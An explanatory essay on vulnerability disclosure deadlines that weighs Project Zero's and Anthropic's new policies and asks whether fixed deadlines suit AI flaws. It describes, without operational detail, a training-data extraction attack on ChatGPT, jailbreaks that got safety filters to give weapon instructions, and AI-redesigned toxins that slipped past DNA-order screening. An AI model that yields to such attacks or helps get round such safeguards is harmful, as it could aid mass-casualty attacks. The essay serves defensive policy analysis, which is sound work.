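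The policy that Anthropic announced on 16 November covers flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. If Anthropic gets no reply, it will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the policy excludes findings that no person has reviewed.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
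| If the vendor patches in time | The date stays the same | Full details 30 days after the patch |
| If attackers are using the flaw | Google's separate seven-day policy | Seven days |
| If the flaw is unusually hard to repair | Rare exceptions, such as for hardware | A timeline agreed with the vendor, for example for critical infrastructure |

Users will notice the second row most. If a vendor patches a serious flaw on day 28, Project Zero's 2028 rule gives users two days to install the patch before the details are public, while Anthropic's rule gives them 30. If there is no patch by day 30, both rules call for publishing the details that day.

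Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage attackers can do with it, but not how likely they are to find it. In the previous section's illustrative model, severity doesn't change the best disclosure date, because a flaw that is twice as dangerous does twice the daily harm both before and after publication. But the model assumes the vendor has unlimited staff. A maintainer with ten reports and time to fix only three has to choose, and a shorter deadline for serious flaws encourages them to fix those first. Project Zero has less need to separate flaws this way because it says it reports only those of substantial severity.

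Tying the deadline to severity can also cause disputes over ratings. In March, Anthropic said it would generally defer to the maintainer's severity rating. If that still holds, a maintainer can get 15 more days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium.

### Are attackers finding the same flaws sooner?

Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that a flaw reported today poses a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported last year. Anthropic said it was seeing more flaws rediscovered as models improved, according to ITPro. Whether a short deadline does more good than harm depends heavily on how often attackers rediscover flaws.

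Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the bounty programme for Google's own products now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. But if the total number of reports also rose fifteenfold, any particular flaw would be no more likely to have a second finder than before. One easy flaw might also account for dozens of duplicates. And the people sending these reports want a reward, so they may search in different places from attackers.

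Some embargoes now last only hours. On 29 April 2026 the security team Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel. A second kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, became public within about two weeks, after its embargo broke within hours. Both flaws affected every major Linux distribution and had public exploits. Neither a 30-day deadline nor the 14-day limit on the linux-distros list helps once an embargo has broken on its first day. The vendor needs to have advice ready to publish at any moment. Project Zero now asks every vendor to plan for sudden disclosure, including with measures other than a patch.

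In October, details of PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP, leaked before their embargo ended, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Ondřej Surý, who maintains PHP packages for two Linux distributions, said in The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running* that the leak brought the patches forward by a day. Once people knew details of the coming fixes, they began using AI to search for the flaws, and waiting for the original release date was no longer safe. On 21 October, Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took services offline as a precaution.

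CERT/CC has long warned that a skilled person who gets a hint about a flaw may be able to find it. AI probably lets less skilled people do this too, which could make one of Project Zero's practices riskier. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within a week of each report which vendor and product the flaw is in. Its list of 3 November 2026, for example, included flaws in Apple's image frameworks that it had reported on 30 October. Project Zero has argued that this doesn't materially help attackers, because all complex software has flaws. The people searching PHP may have had more to go on than a product's name, but the argument seems weaker when anyone can ask a model to search a named component.

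Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, leaked in November. Calif, the research firm that had also handled PHP2Shell, went public early on 17 November, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon. Leaks happened long before AI, so these two cases are poor evidence of how often people independently find the same flaw. They still support shorter embargoes, because a secret kept for 30 days has less time to leak than one kept for 90.

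There is also direct evidence that attackers are automating their searches for flaws. On 16 November, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported finding an exposed server with an attacker's system for researching flaws and developing attacks that use them. We can't tell from one server how many flaws attackers find this way, or whether defenders have reported the same ones.

Rediscovery has probably become more common, but this evidence doesn't give a daily rate for calculating a deadline. Anthropic has started publishing records that might help estimate one. Its disclosure dashboard lists 7,349 findings that it has reported or plans to report, each with a date and an encoded fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. If someone else announces the same flaw before then, the two dates will show how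 long it took for a second finder to appear, though the first date comes from Anthropic's own records.

### When the patch gives the flaw away

Project Zero now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is out, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". In the honeypot study of 2002 and 2003, attackers took an average of 16 days to exploit a flaw that was disclosed together with its patch. A language model can do much of the work of comparing the old code with the new to find the flaw.

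The danger is to people who haven't installed the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from publicly disclosed flaws that remain unpatched on some devices.

If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch on the first day, there is good reason to drop the 30-day adoption window. Waiting keeps the details mainly from defenders, who usually can't study patches as closely as attackers do. Project Zero adds that the delay gives people a false sense of secrecy. But this argument doesn't justify shortening the 90 days before the window, because attackers have no patch to study until the vendor releases one.

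Anthropic apparently accepts only part of this argument, since it has shortened its wait after a patch but not abolished it. Another part of Google, its bounty programme, will also wait at least 30 days after a fix before automatically publishing reports that earn at least $10,000, starting with those submitted from 1 December 2026. This programme is meant to teach other researchers, and finders may publish on their own after giving reasonable notice, so the two rules don't directly conflict. Still, Google would have little reason to wait 30 days if secrecy after a patch were worthless.

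Java4Shell suggests that exploits may still be worth keeping private after a flaw is disclosed. Calif described the flaw once the fixes came out but held back its exploits for particular applications. According to Hackaday, every target needs its own custom setup, so an attacker who understood the flaw still had work to do before breaking into a particular server. That work may get easier as AI models improve.

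Java users needed the extra time because fixing the flaw means replacing Java everywhere it runs, including inside packaged applications that carry their own copy. Until then, they can turn off the faulty feature with a startup setting. Project Zero hopes the new policy will push vendors to shorten the time users are exposed, either by distributing patches faster or by first protecting users in some other way.

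### More reports than repairs

Project Zero says it finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Silvanovich says negotiating with vendors over whether each flaw is fixed or qualifies for a grace period is "quickly becoming unmanageable". This explains why Project Zero wants a simple rule, but not why the rule should be 30 days, because a vendor with more flaws to repair and the same number of engineers would need more time.

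Other totals are much larger. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos models to search their own systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. VulnCheck has counted 100,000 flaws so far in 2026, more than twice its total for 2025. The Glasswing figure is higher, presumably because companies don't publish most of the flaws they find in their own systems.

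Finding a flaw is now much faster than fixing it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports.

Maintainers may eventually fix more than 12% of the flaws, because the total includes recent reports and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check may also be false alarms. But outside security firms had confirmed the other 1,862, and Anthropic knew of no patch for at least 1,233 of those.

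The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws but had reported fewer than a third of them to maintainers. Somebody else may have already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says that it and its partners also lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. The deadline period doesn't start until a flaw is reported, so unreported flaws can stay secret indefinitely without any deadline passing.

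A shorter deadline could make that wait longer. In its March policy, Anthropic promised to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Suppose a project can repair two flaws a month and a model has found eight. If Anthropic reports all eight together with a 30-day deadline, six will become public without a patch. If it reports two a month, the project can meet every deadline, but it won't hear about the last two flaws until day 90, and an attacker could use a model to find them before then. Counting the deadline from the report works well when finders report flaws immediately, but it leaves out much of the delay when they have a backlog.

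### Can vendors meet the new deadline?

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". Silvanovich answered that every flaw Project Zero had reported to a volunteer-run project in 2026 was fixed in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31.

That is impressive but not conclusive, because Project Zero sends detailed reports, often suggests a patch, and accounts for only a small part of what maintainers receive. Maintainers may have put its reports ahead of others. Anthropic's thousands of reports are a better test of the workload Hutchins had in mind, and most of those flaws have no known patch.

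Surý's experience also supports Hutchins. His employer, which develops software that helps computers find each other on the internet, has seen a sharp rise in reports this year, though relatively few were serious. Someone has to read even the reports that turn out not to be serious, and PHP depends largely on a handful of volunteers. Project Zero says vendors can reasonably treat low-quality reports differently, but this saves time only after a maintainer has identified them.

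Anthropic acknowledged that shorter deadlines could add pressure on maintainers. It promised to include practical guidance with every report, and a patch or mitigation where possible. A good suggested patch could save maintainers days of work, but they would still have to test and release it. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was less hopeful, saying "we're well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'".

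Anthropic also gave maintainers 30 more days to fix high and critical flaws that had already passed the old 90-day deadline. It will publish those that remain unfixed from 1 January 2027, according to IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*. Anthropic had therefore not been publishing every serious flaw on day 90, which gave maintainers some reason to doubt that it would. They may take the 30-day deadline more seriously if Anthropic does publish in January.

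The vendors that receive the most reports from Project Zero worried instead that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and might push vendors to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones. They also worried that some vendors that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero chose to phase in the change on a schedule it called "challenging but realistic".

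Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' objection fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". His argument is persuasive if attackers already know about the flaw, but otherwise they will learn about it from Project Zero.

AI also makes it more dangerous to publish a flaw without a patch. Project Zero used to defend doing so on the grounds that there were few such flaws and that turning a report into an attack took skill and money. More flaws and better models weaken both arguments. AI makes staying silent riskier too, but when users have no way to protect themselves, only that risk favours a shorter deadline.

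Project Zero's recent tables include 84 flaws whose 90 days had passed, and vendors fixed only 20 of them within 35 days. If vendors had worked at the same speed under a 30-day deadline, at least three quarters of these flaws would have become public without a patch. In the previous section's model, a 30-day deadline did more harm than good if more than about 36% of vendors still needed 90 days, even assuming that flaws were often rediscovered and that publication caused no extra daily harm.

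Vendors may not keep working at that speed. Many of the fixes arrived around day 90, and some of those vendors could probably have finished sooner. Most of the vendors in the tables are large companies that can hire more engineers, unlike the volunteers Hutchins was worried about.

However, a 30-day deadline will be a problem for companies that release patches monthly. Microsoft releases patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so its regular releases are 28 or 35 days apart. If Project Zero reports a flaw the day after a release, the next one may be 34 days away. Without the grace period that Google introduced in 2015 for such cases, Microsoft would have to release a separate patch or accept that the flaw would be published four days before the regular one.

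The gradual schedule will also provide better evidence about whether deadlines work. Vendors fixed 35 of the 84 flaws between day 70 and day 104. If similar fixes arrive shortly before day 60 in 2027 and shortly before day 30 in 2028, the deadline is probably determining when vendors finish. If they keep arriving around day 80, Project Zero will be publishing many more unpatched flaws and will have good reason to reconsider the cut to 30 days. AI tools could also speed up repairs during this period, so it would still be useful to compare these fixes with vendors' other fixes.

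### A date that no longer waits for a patch

Before November, a vendor's progress on a patch could change Project Zero's publication date. Under Full X, a flaw becomes public on the same day whether the vendor patches it on day 5 or never. The 2020 trial was nearly the same, but it made an exception for vendors that were about to finish a patch.

Deadlines are being cut partly because it has become harder to define when a flaw is "fixed". Project Zero and a vendor sometimes needed several exchanges to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, especially when the code wasn't public or didn't go directly to users. Vendors are also starting to respond in other ways, such as temporarily disabling the affected part of a program, which may protect users completely while leaving the flaw in the code. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed flaws and say when they haven't, but it no longer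 needs to settle that before publishing.

Under the simpler rule, Project Zero apparently no longer publishes a flaw at once when the vendor refuses to fix it, so users can lose up to 90 days in which they could have switched to another product. A 30-day deadline limits that delay to 30 days, which is one advantage that doesn't depend on how fast vendors work.

Project Zero still considered how long vendors need to repair flaws when it chose the 30-day deadline. It consulted vendors, delayed the change until 2028 so that they could prepare, and said it would continue to make rare exceptions for hardware. If only the speed of attackers mattered, it could have moved to 30 days at once. The deadline is still based on a judgement about how quickly vendors in general can protect users, but Project Zero will now apply it even when a particular vendor doesn't intend to protect its users.

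## Have fixed deadlines worked for flaws in AI models?

In 2023 researchers gave OpenAI a standard 90-day deadline before publishing an attack they had found. OpenAI blocked the attack before they published, but the weakness that made it possible remained. In a case that began that autumn, researchers found that AI-designed toxins could get past the checks on DNA orders. They set no deadline and delayed publication until the companies that run the checks had updated their software.

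### Memorised text in ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT output text memorised from its training data. The team, from Google DeepMind and several universities, recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. Some of the output contained personal details, including a real email address and phone number.

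According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a member of the research team noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly on 11 July 2023, while they were working on a different paper. On 31 July the team realised that the output was training data. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. The team chose 90 days because that was the standard period.

In early August, before the 90 days began, several other researchers came across the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly. Like the team at first, they didn't realise where the text came from. So the embargo did more to keep the explanation private than the exploit. Others found the behaviour in only about a month, though one case isn't enough to estimate a rate of rediscovery.

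OpenAI did use the time. When 404 Media tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused the request. In The Decoder's tests, GPT-4 blocked the attack, and an older model no longer leaked text through OpenAI's own service for developers. That older model still produced stray text on Microsoft's Azure cloud, though the reporter couldn't confirm that it was training data. A vendor that hosts its own product has less of an advantage when another company also hosts a copy.

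Nasr and colleagues distinguish between blocking an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. In the invented clinic case, the vendor could block the exploit by making the login box reject the one string the finder reported, but the vulnerability would remain if other strings also unlocked the files. For ChatGPT, the exploit was a particular kind of request. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised some of its training data and that an unusual request could make it abandon its normal behaviour. The team warned that very different attacks might exploit the same weakness, and SecurityWeek repeated the warning when it reported that the original attack no longer worked.

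The memorised text was also hard to detect. In standard tests, ChatGPT revealed almost none of it, because its training as a helpful assistant had hidden the text without removing it. The new attack made the model reveal training data 150 times as often as earlier attacks had. Among the models the team tested, larger and more capable ones were more vulnerable, so newer models would not necessarily solve the problem.

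A longer wait probably wouldn't have helped much, since nobody had a full fix on the way. When Microsoft asked Project Zero for two more days in 2015, it had a patch and a release date. OpenAI had only a block, which it could presumably have added in much less than 90 days. We don't know when OpenAI made the change, so we can't tell whether it acted sooner because of the deadline.

Unlike users of ordinary software, the people at risk had no update to install and no feature to switch off. Someone whose phone number was in the training data might never have used ChatGPT. Publication was more useful to other developers, whom the team warned against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. The team had also sent drafts to the makers of several models that anyone can download, who could change their next version but not the copies people already had.

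### Redesigned toxins and DNA orders

Scientists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it. The company first runs the order through screening software that looks for sequences linked to toxins and dangerous germs. According to The Tech (2025), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began a project to find out whether AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software would miss it. He was preparing at the time for an October 2023 workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design.

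Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, used freely available AI tools to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin on a computer. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), helped test the variants, which passed the existing filters. Horvitz and Wittmann's first internal report, listed on the project's page, is dated 27 October 2023.

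They then had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's security staff suggested following the approach of a computer emergency response team, such as CERT/CC. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, joined the group to work on a repair. The group reasoned that it could include anyone able to reproduce the experiment within a few hours, since there was little left to hide from them.

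The group worked in confidence for ten months with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports the results. Before the work began, some screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. After the updates, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely to work like the original protein.

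That is a large improvement on filters that had let the first variants through, but 97% is an average, so some tools may do worse. It also leaves out variants judged less likely to work, a judgement based on computer predictions. An updated tool can't stop an order placed with a supplier that doesn't use it, though Microsoft says suppliers have adopted the updates globally.

*Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, just over 23 months after the internal report. Microsoft says the group delayed disclosure until the protections were "in place and widely adopted". The group waited for the fix to be deployed (D in CERT/CC's model), not just ready (F).

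Some of the material is still secret. The group sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they could be, and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS may release material when the risk subsides, but there is no date for this, and Microsoft has given it an endowment to run the system permanently.

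### Why the screening companies could fix it

People could still use AI to redesign toxins however long the group stayed silent, because the tools were open source. But a would-be poisoner needs someone to make the DNA, and the wait gave the companies that make it time to update their screening.

It also helped that there were few companies to reach. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, describes DNA synthesis as concentrated among a few commercial suppliers, although desktop synthesis machines may change that. A software vendor, by contrast, may have millions of customers who each have to install a patch.

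The suppliers and software makers had good reason to act without a threat of publication. Their business depends on customers and governments trusting the screening, and several of them worked on the repair and co-wrote the study. The finders also helped to build the tests and the updates, rather than only reporting the flaw and setting a deadline. This case is therefore weak evidence about vendors who ignore reports, the problem CERT/CC and Google introduced deadlines to solve.

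A 90-day deadline counted from the date of the internal report would have expired on 25 January 2024, probably with most of the ten months' work still to do. Publishing then would have told people with access to the same free tools that some filters were unreliable. But waiting was also risky because someone else could have repeated Horvitz's idea during those months, though nobody has measured how likely that was. If a major supplier had refused to update its software, the group would have had no set date to stop waiting.

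Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher at the Broad Institute who was not involved in the study, told The Tech that it was among the first to offer "really clear evidence" of the problem. However, the repair will need repeating. According to IDT, the study recommends continuously testing screening tools against new variants. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has seen before is a significant future challenge.

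### Developers' rules for reported safeguard failures

Most reports of flaws in AI models concern safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, which are meant to stop a model from helping with something harmful. A way around a safeguard is called a jailbreak. The developer can often block a jailbreak, so there is a reason to delay publishing it until then, but few developers offer a clear process with an end date.

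*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) surveyed the options for disclosing jailbreaks to the largest developers. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they know the process well but have a stake in changing it. The table combines their findings from August 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025.

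| What the finder reports | Who can use the channel | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security flaws in Anthropic's systems | Anyone | After written notice from Anthropic |
| Cyber jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | When the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at Anthropic or OpenAI | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with the developer's express consent |
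| Jailbreaks of models from Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI | Outside the scope of any disclosure programme | No agreed rule |

None of these rules contains a fixed deadline. The agreement for Anthropic's weapons-related programme bars participants from disclosing even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already resolved. Keeping the details secret after a repair can still make sense if a similar attack might work, but a permanent ban on mentioning the case also hides how long the repair took.

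From January 2027, Anthropic will give others 30 days to fix a serious flaw in their software. It sets no comparable limit for flaws in its own systems, though it says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Most bug bounty programmes have similar rules, but someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can stay out of these programmes and set her own deadline. Someone who does the same with a jailbreak may have broken the developer's terms of use by testing the model, and the legal protection offered for security research may not clearly cover her.

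An AI company may also fail to answer a report, which is an old problem with software vendors. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report. If this were an ordinary software flaw, CERT/CC would publish it after 45 days. But publishing a working jailbreak of this kind could help somebody cause mass harm, so a finder's threat to publish isn't very credible.

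### Is a safeguard failure quick to repair?

Google has told researchers that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

The distinction between an exploit and a vulnerability explains part of this disagreement. A developer may be able to block a known jailbreak quickly but may need much longer to make a model resist all similar ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers from the United States and Britain found several ways around the company's filters. Anthropic patched some of them, but one jailbreak led it to restructure the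 safeguard because a patch for that jailbreak alone would have left related attacks open.

This account comes from Anthropic, which doesn't say how long either kind of repair took. Some of the testing took place before Anthropic released the models. A repair at that stage doesn't leave the public exposed, however long it takes, if the developer is willing to delay the release.

After a model is released, how much one repair helps depends partly on how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Research by one of the essay's two authors found tens to hundreds of broad jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If there are hundreds, blocking one may make little difference to an attacker, much as Rescorla argued in 2004 about software flaws. His argument is weaker if one repair blocks many jailbreaks. A developer that uses the embargo only to block the reported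 request may therefore meet the deadline without making anyone much safer.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than flaws in ordinary software, because the models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic. The flaws can still be easy to exploit. Project Zero already found it hard to agree with vendors on when a software flaw counted as fixed, and with a jailbreak, the person who finds it and the model's developer may not even agree on what the flaw is.

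### Proposals for an embargo with an end

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports, judge their severity, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The organisation would set a limited embargo that gives developers "reasonable time to fix" the flaw, after which the finder could publish. They don't give a number of days. They describe the older custom in computer security as an embargo of a few months, but don't argue that this would suit AI models.

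Their proposal would also let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, though non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. The organisation would publish how long each model's repairs took. A deadline would then put some pressure on a developer without giving attackers a working jailbreak. Users would learn little they could act on, because they can't repair a model's filters.

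The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so it matters that finders tell every affected developer at once. The current agreements don't make clear whether a finder who reports to one developer may warn the others. Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings, and its older disclosure policy encourages separate reports to each affected company.

In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. If CERT/CC handled these like other reports, its usual 45-day deadline would apply. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers agreeing to take part.

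Britain's AI Security Institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The two bodies said bounty programmes could be a useful way to deal with jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reported that they also warned that a developer needs sound internal processes first, or it might not handle reports properly. A deadline won't help if a company has nobody to read the report or change the filter.

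Millett, who works at IBBIS, doubts that fixed deadlines suit flaws in DNA screening. He accepts a deadline for an ordinary software flaw in a screening tool if the maker can produce and distribute a patch in time. But a flaw that lets somebody obtain dangerous DNA may take longer to fix than the 45 days CISA allows, or may be impossible to fix. He would still want the finder to report it privately to toolmakers, policymakers and biosecurity specialists.

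Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) reach a similar view in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, which discusses embargoes, or periods when developers hold back AI models with biological uses. They argue that an embargo "matters only if it can be used to fix problems during it", and cite Wittmann and colleagues' work as an example of defenders using an early warning. They consider 30 days useful for a software release but a poor measure of whether biological defences are ready. They would end the embargo when there was evidence of a result, such as an updated screening protocol or a completed audit.

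Waiting for evidence of a fix suits the DNA case better than a fixed date does, but it would have suited the ChatGPT case badly. If Nasr and colleagues had waited for evidence that OpenAI had solved memorisation, they might have waited for years while other people found new attacks. Once OpenAI had blocked the exploit, further secrecy would have achieved little, and other developers needed the warning. In the DNA case, the companies still had work to do long after day 90, and each update closed part of the gap. How useful each wait was depended much more on who could change something, and whether the finders had told them, than on the number of days. We can't infer from either case how long to wait when no one has a defence to repair.

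## Why does a deadline fail when a hazardous AI capability has no remedy?

A disclosure deadline makes sense if four things are true:

- Somebody can produce a remedy, and the threat of publication gives them a reason to hurry.
- The remedy takes a roughly predictable time, so the finder can choose a sensible date.
- Publication does little harm once people have the remedy.
- Attackers might find the flaw on their own, so silence isn't safe either.

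For most software flaws, these are roughly true. When an AI model can give real help with making a weapon, perhaps only the last one is true. The finder then has good reason to worry about staying silent, but no reason to think that publishing on day 90 would help anyone.

### The toxic-molecule study

In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, was preparing a talk on how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to speak. The company's MegaSyn program proposes new molecules and normally gives lower scores to those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the company's researchers made the program reward toxicity instead and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

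In less than six hours, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included VX and many other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these nerve agents. MegaSyn also generated new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recounts how the team handled publication. Spiez Laboratory read and approved the article before the team submitted it. The team left out details of the method but let the journal's reviewers see them, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. After five months, the journal accidentally released the article before telling the team. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*,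 Ekins says he would never share the molecules, though people emailed to ask for them.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, rightly says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool, not that these particular molecules are toxic. An expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* said that making such compounds and handling them safely still takes sophisticated chemistry, especially when nobody has studied their properties. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons.

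The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI has made chemical attacks more likely. It is still a useful test case for disclosure deadlines, because the researchers had a finding that might help a poisoner and no vendor to report it to.

### Whom would the deadline press?

The company was the only obvious candidate. But it had not licensed MegaSyn to anyone, and it had built the program from public training data and software much like what anyone could download. If the company had deleted MegaSyn the next morning, an attacker would have lost nothing.

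A large developer with a popular chatbot is a better target for a deadline, because it can add safeguards. But safeguards leave the capability in place, and removing it is much harder to do or to confirm. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), evaluations can't prove that a model entirely lacks hazardous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that reliably explained how to build bombs if the user asked in Morse code, a flaw testers discovered only after its release. A software vendor can usually show that the reported attack no longer works and point to the line of code it changed, but an AI developer can show only that the attack no longer works.

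Developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, found that leaving out the sensitive data doesn't work well, because a model can extrapolate from the rest. MegaSyn's rediscovery of VX fits that finding. The researchers had more success adding random errors to the sensitive data, which made a model's predictions worse there. Their chemical test used a harmless property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, as a stand-in for toxicity. If the method also works for toxicity, it could make future datasets safer to share, but it can't change the data people already have.

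### What would be different on day 90?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders more, because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. Other fields lack one or more of these advantages.

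In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in offices and hotels around the world. Some viruses are even harder to remedy. There is still no vaccine against HIV after decades of work. A finder who gave 90 days' notice of either problem would have had no reason to expect a remedy by the deadline, or even years later.

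Publication also does more harm when no remedy is coming. Once most users have patched a software flaw, its details lose much of their value to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A country that learned how to build a centrifuge was closer to having a bomb, but the blueprint would not have helped its neighbour build a better shelter. The knowledge would have been just as useful to an attacker ten years later.

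Project Zero used to publish a flaw immediately when a vendor refused to fix it, partly so that users could switch to another product. That reason doesn't apply to an AI capability that could help someone make a weapon, because the people at risk can't protect themselves by switching products.

AI researchers have nevertheless used software security to judge how long a delay is reasonable. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt the model and published it. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay of several months was too long, since software researchers often wait only about a month. But software researchers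 wait that month to give a vendor time to write a patch. No patch was coming for fake reviews, so the software practice was no basis for choosing between one month and six.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They compared fields rather than counting attacks. Most of their AI examples were faked text and voices, which exploit ordinary trust between people. A model that helps with weapons is closer to their virus and uranium cases, where their argument seems stronger. They also set aside the other benefits of open research, such as faster progress, so a paper could make misuse slightly easier and still be worth publishing.

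### Would attackers get there anyway?

Others might discover the capability on their own, which is the best reason to doubt that silence is safe. How likely this is depends on what the secret is. The toxic-molecule study reversed a score, an idea that anyone who works with such programs could have had. A capability that appears only in a model that is very expensive to train is harder to reproduce, because an attacker who guesses that it exists still needs the model.

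The danger of publishing also depends on the attacker. Campbell and colleagues divide potential misusers by their resources. A state can hire experts and rebuild the datasets and models, so it gains little from publication. An ordinary person may understand the article and still be unable to make the chemical. Between them are groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that made sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it. A finder estimating how soon others will have the capability should consider the people in this zone. Publication can still be dangerous even if some government probably has the capability already.

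Researchers often defend publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise every team can use the others as an excuse. This is good advice if the field could agree on a rule, but it is less useful if the other team has no interest in the rule and is about to release a model for anyone to download.

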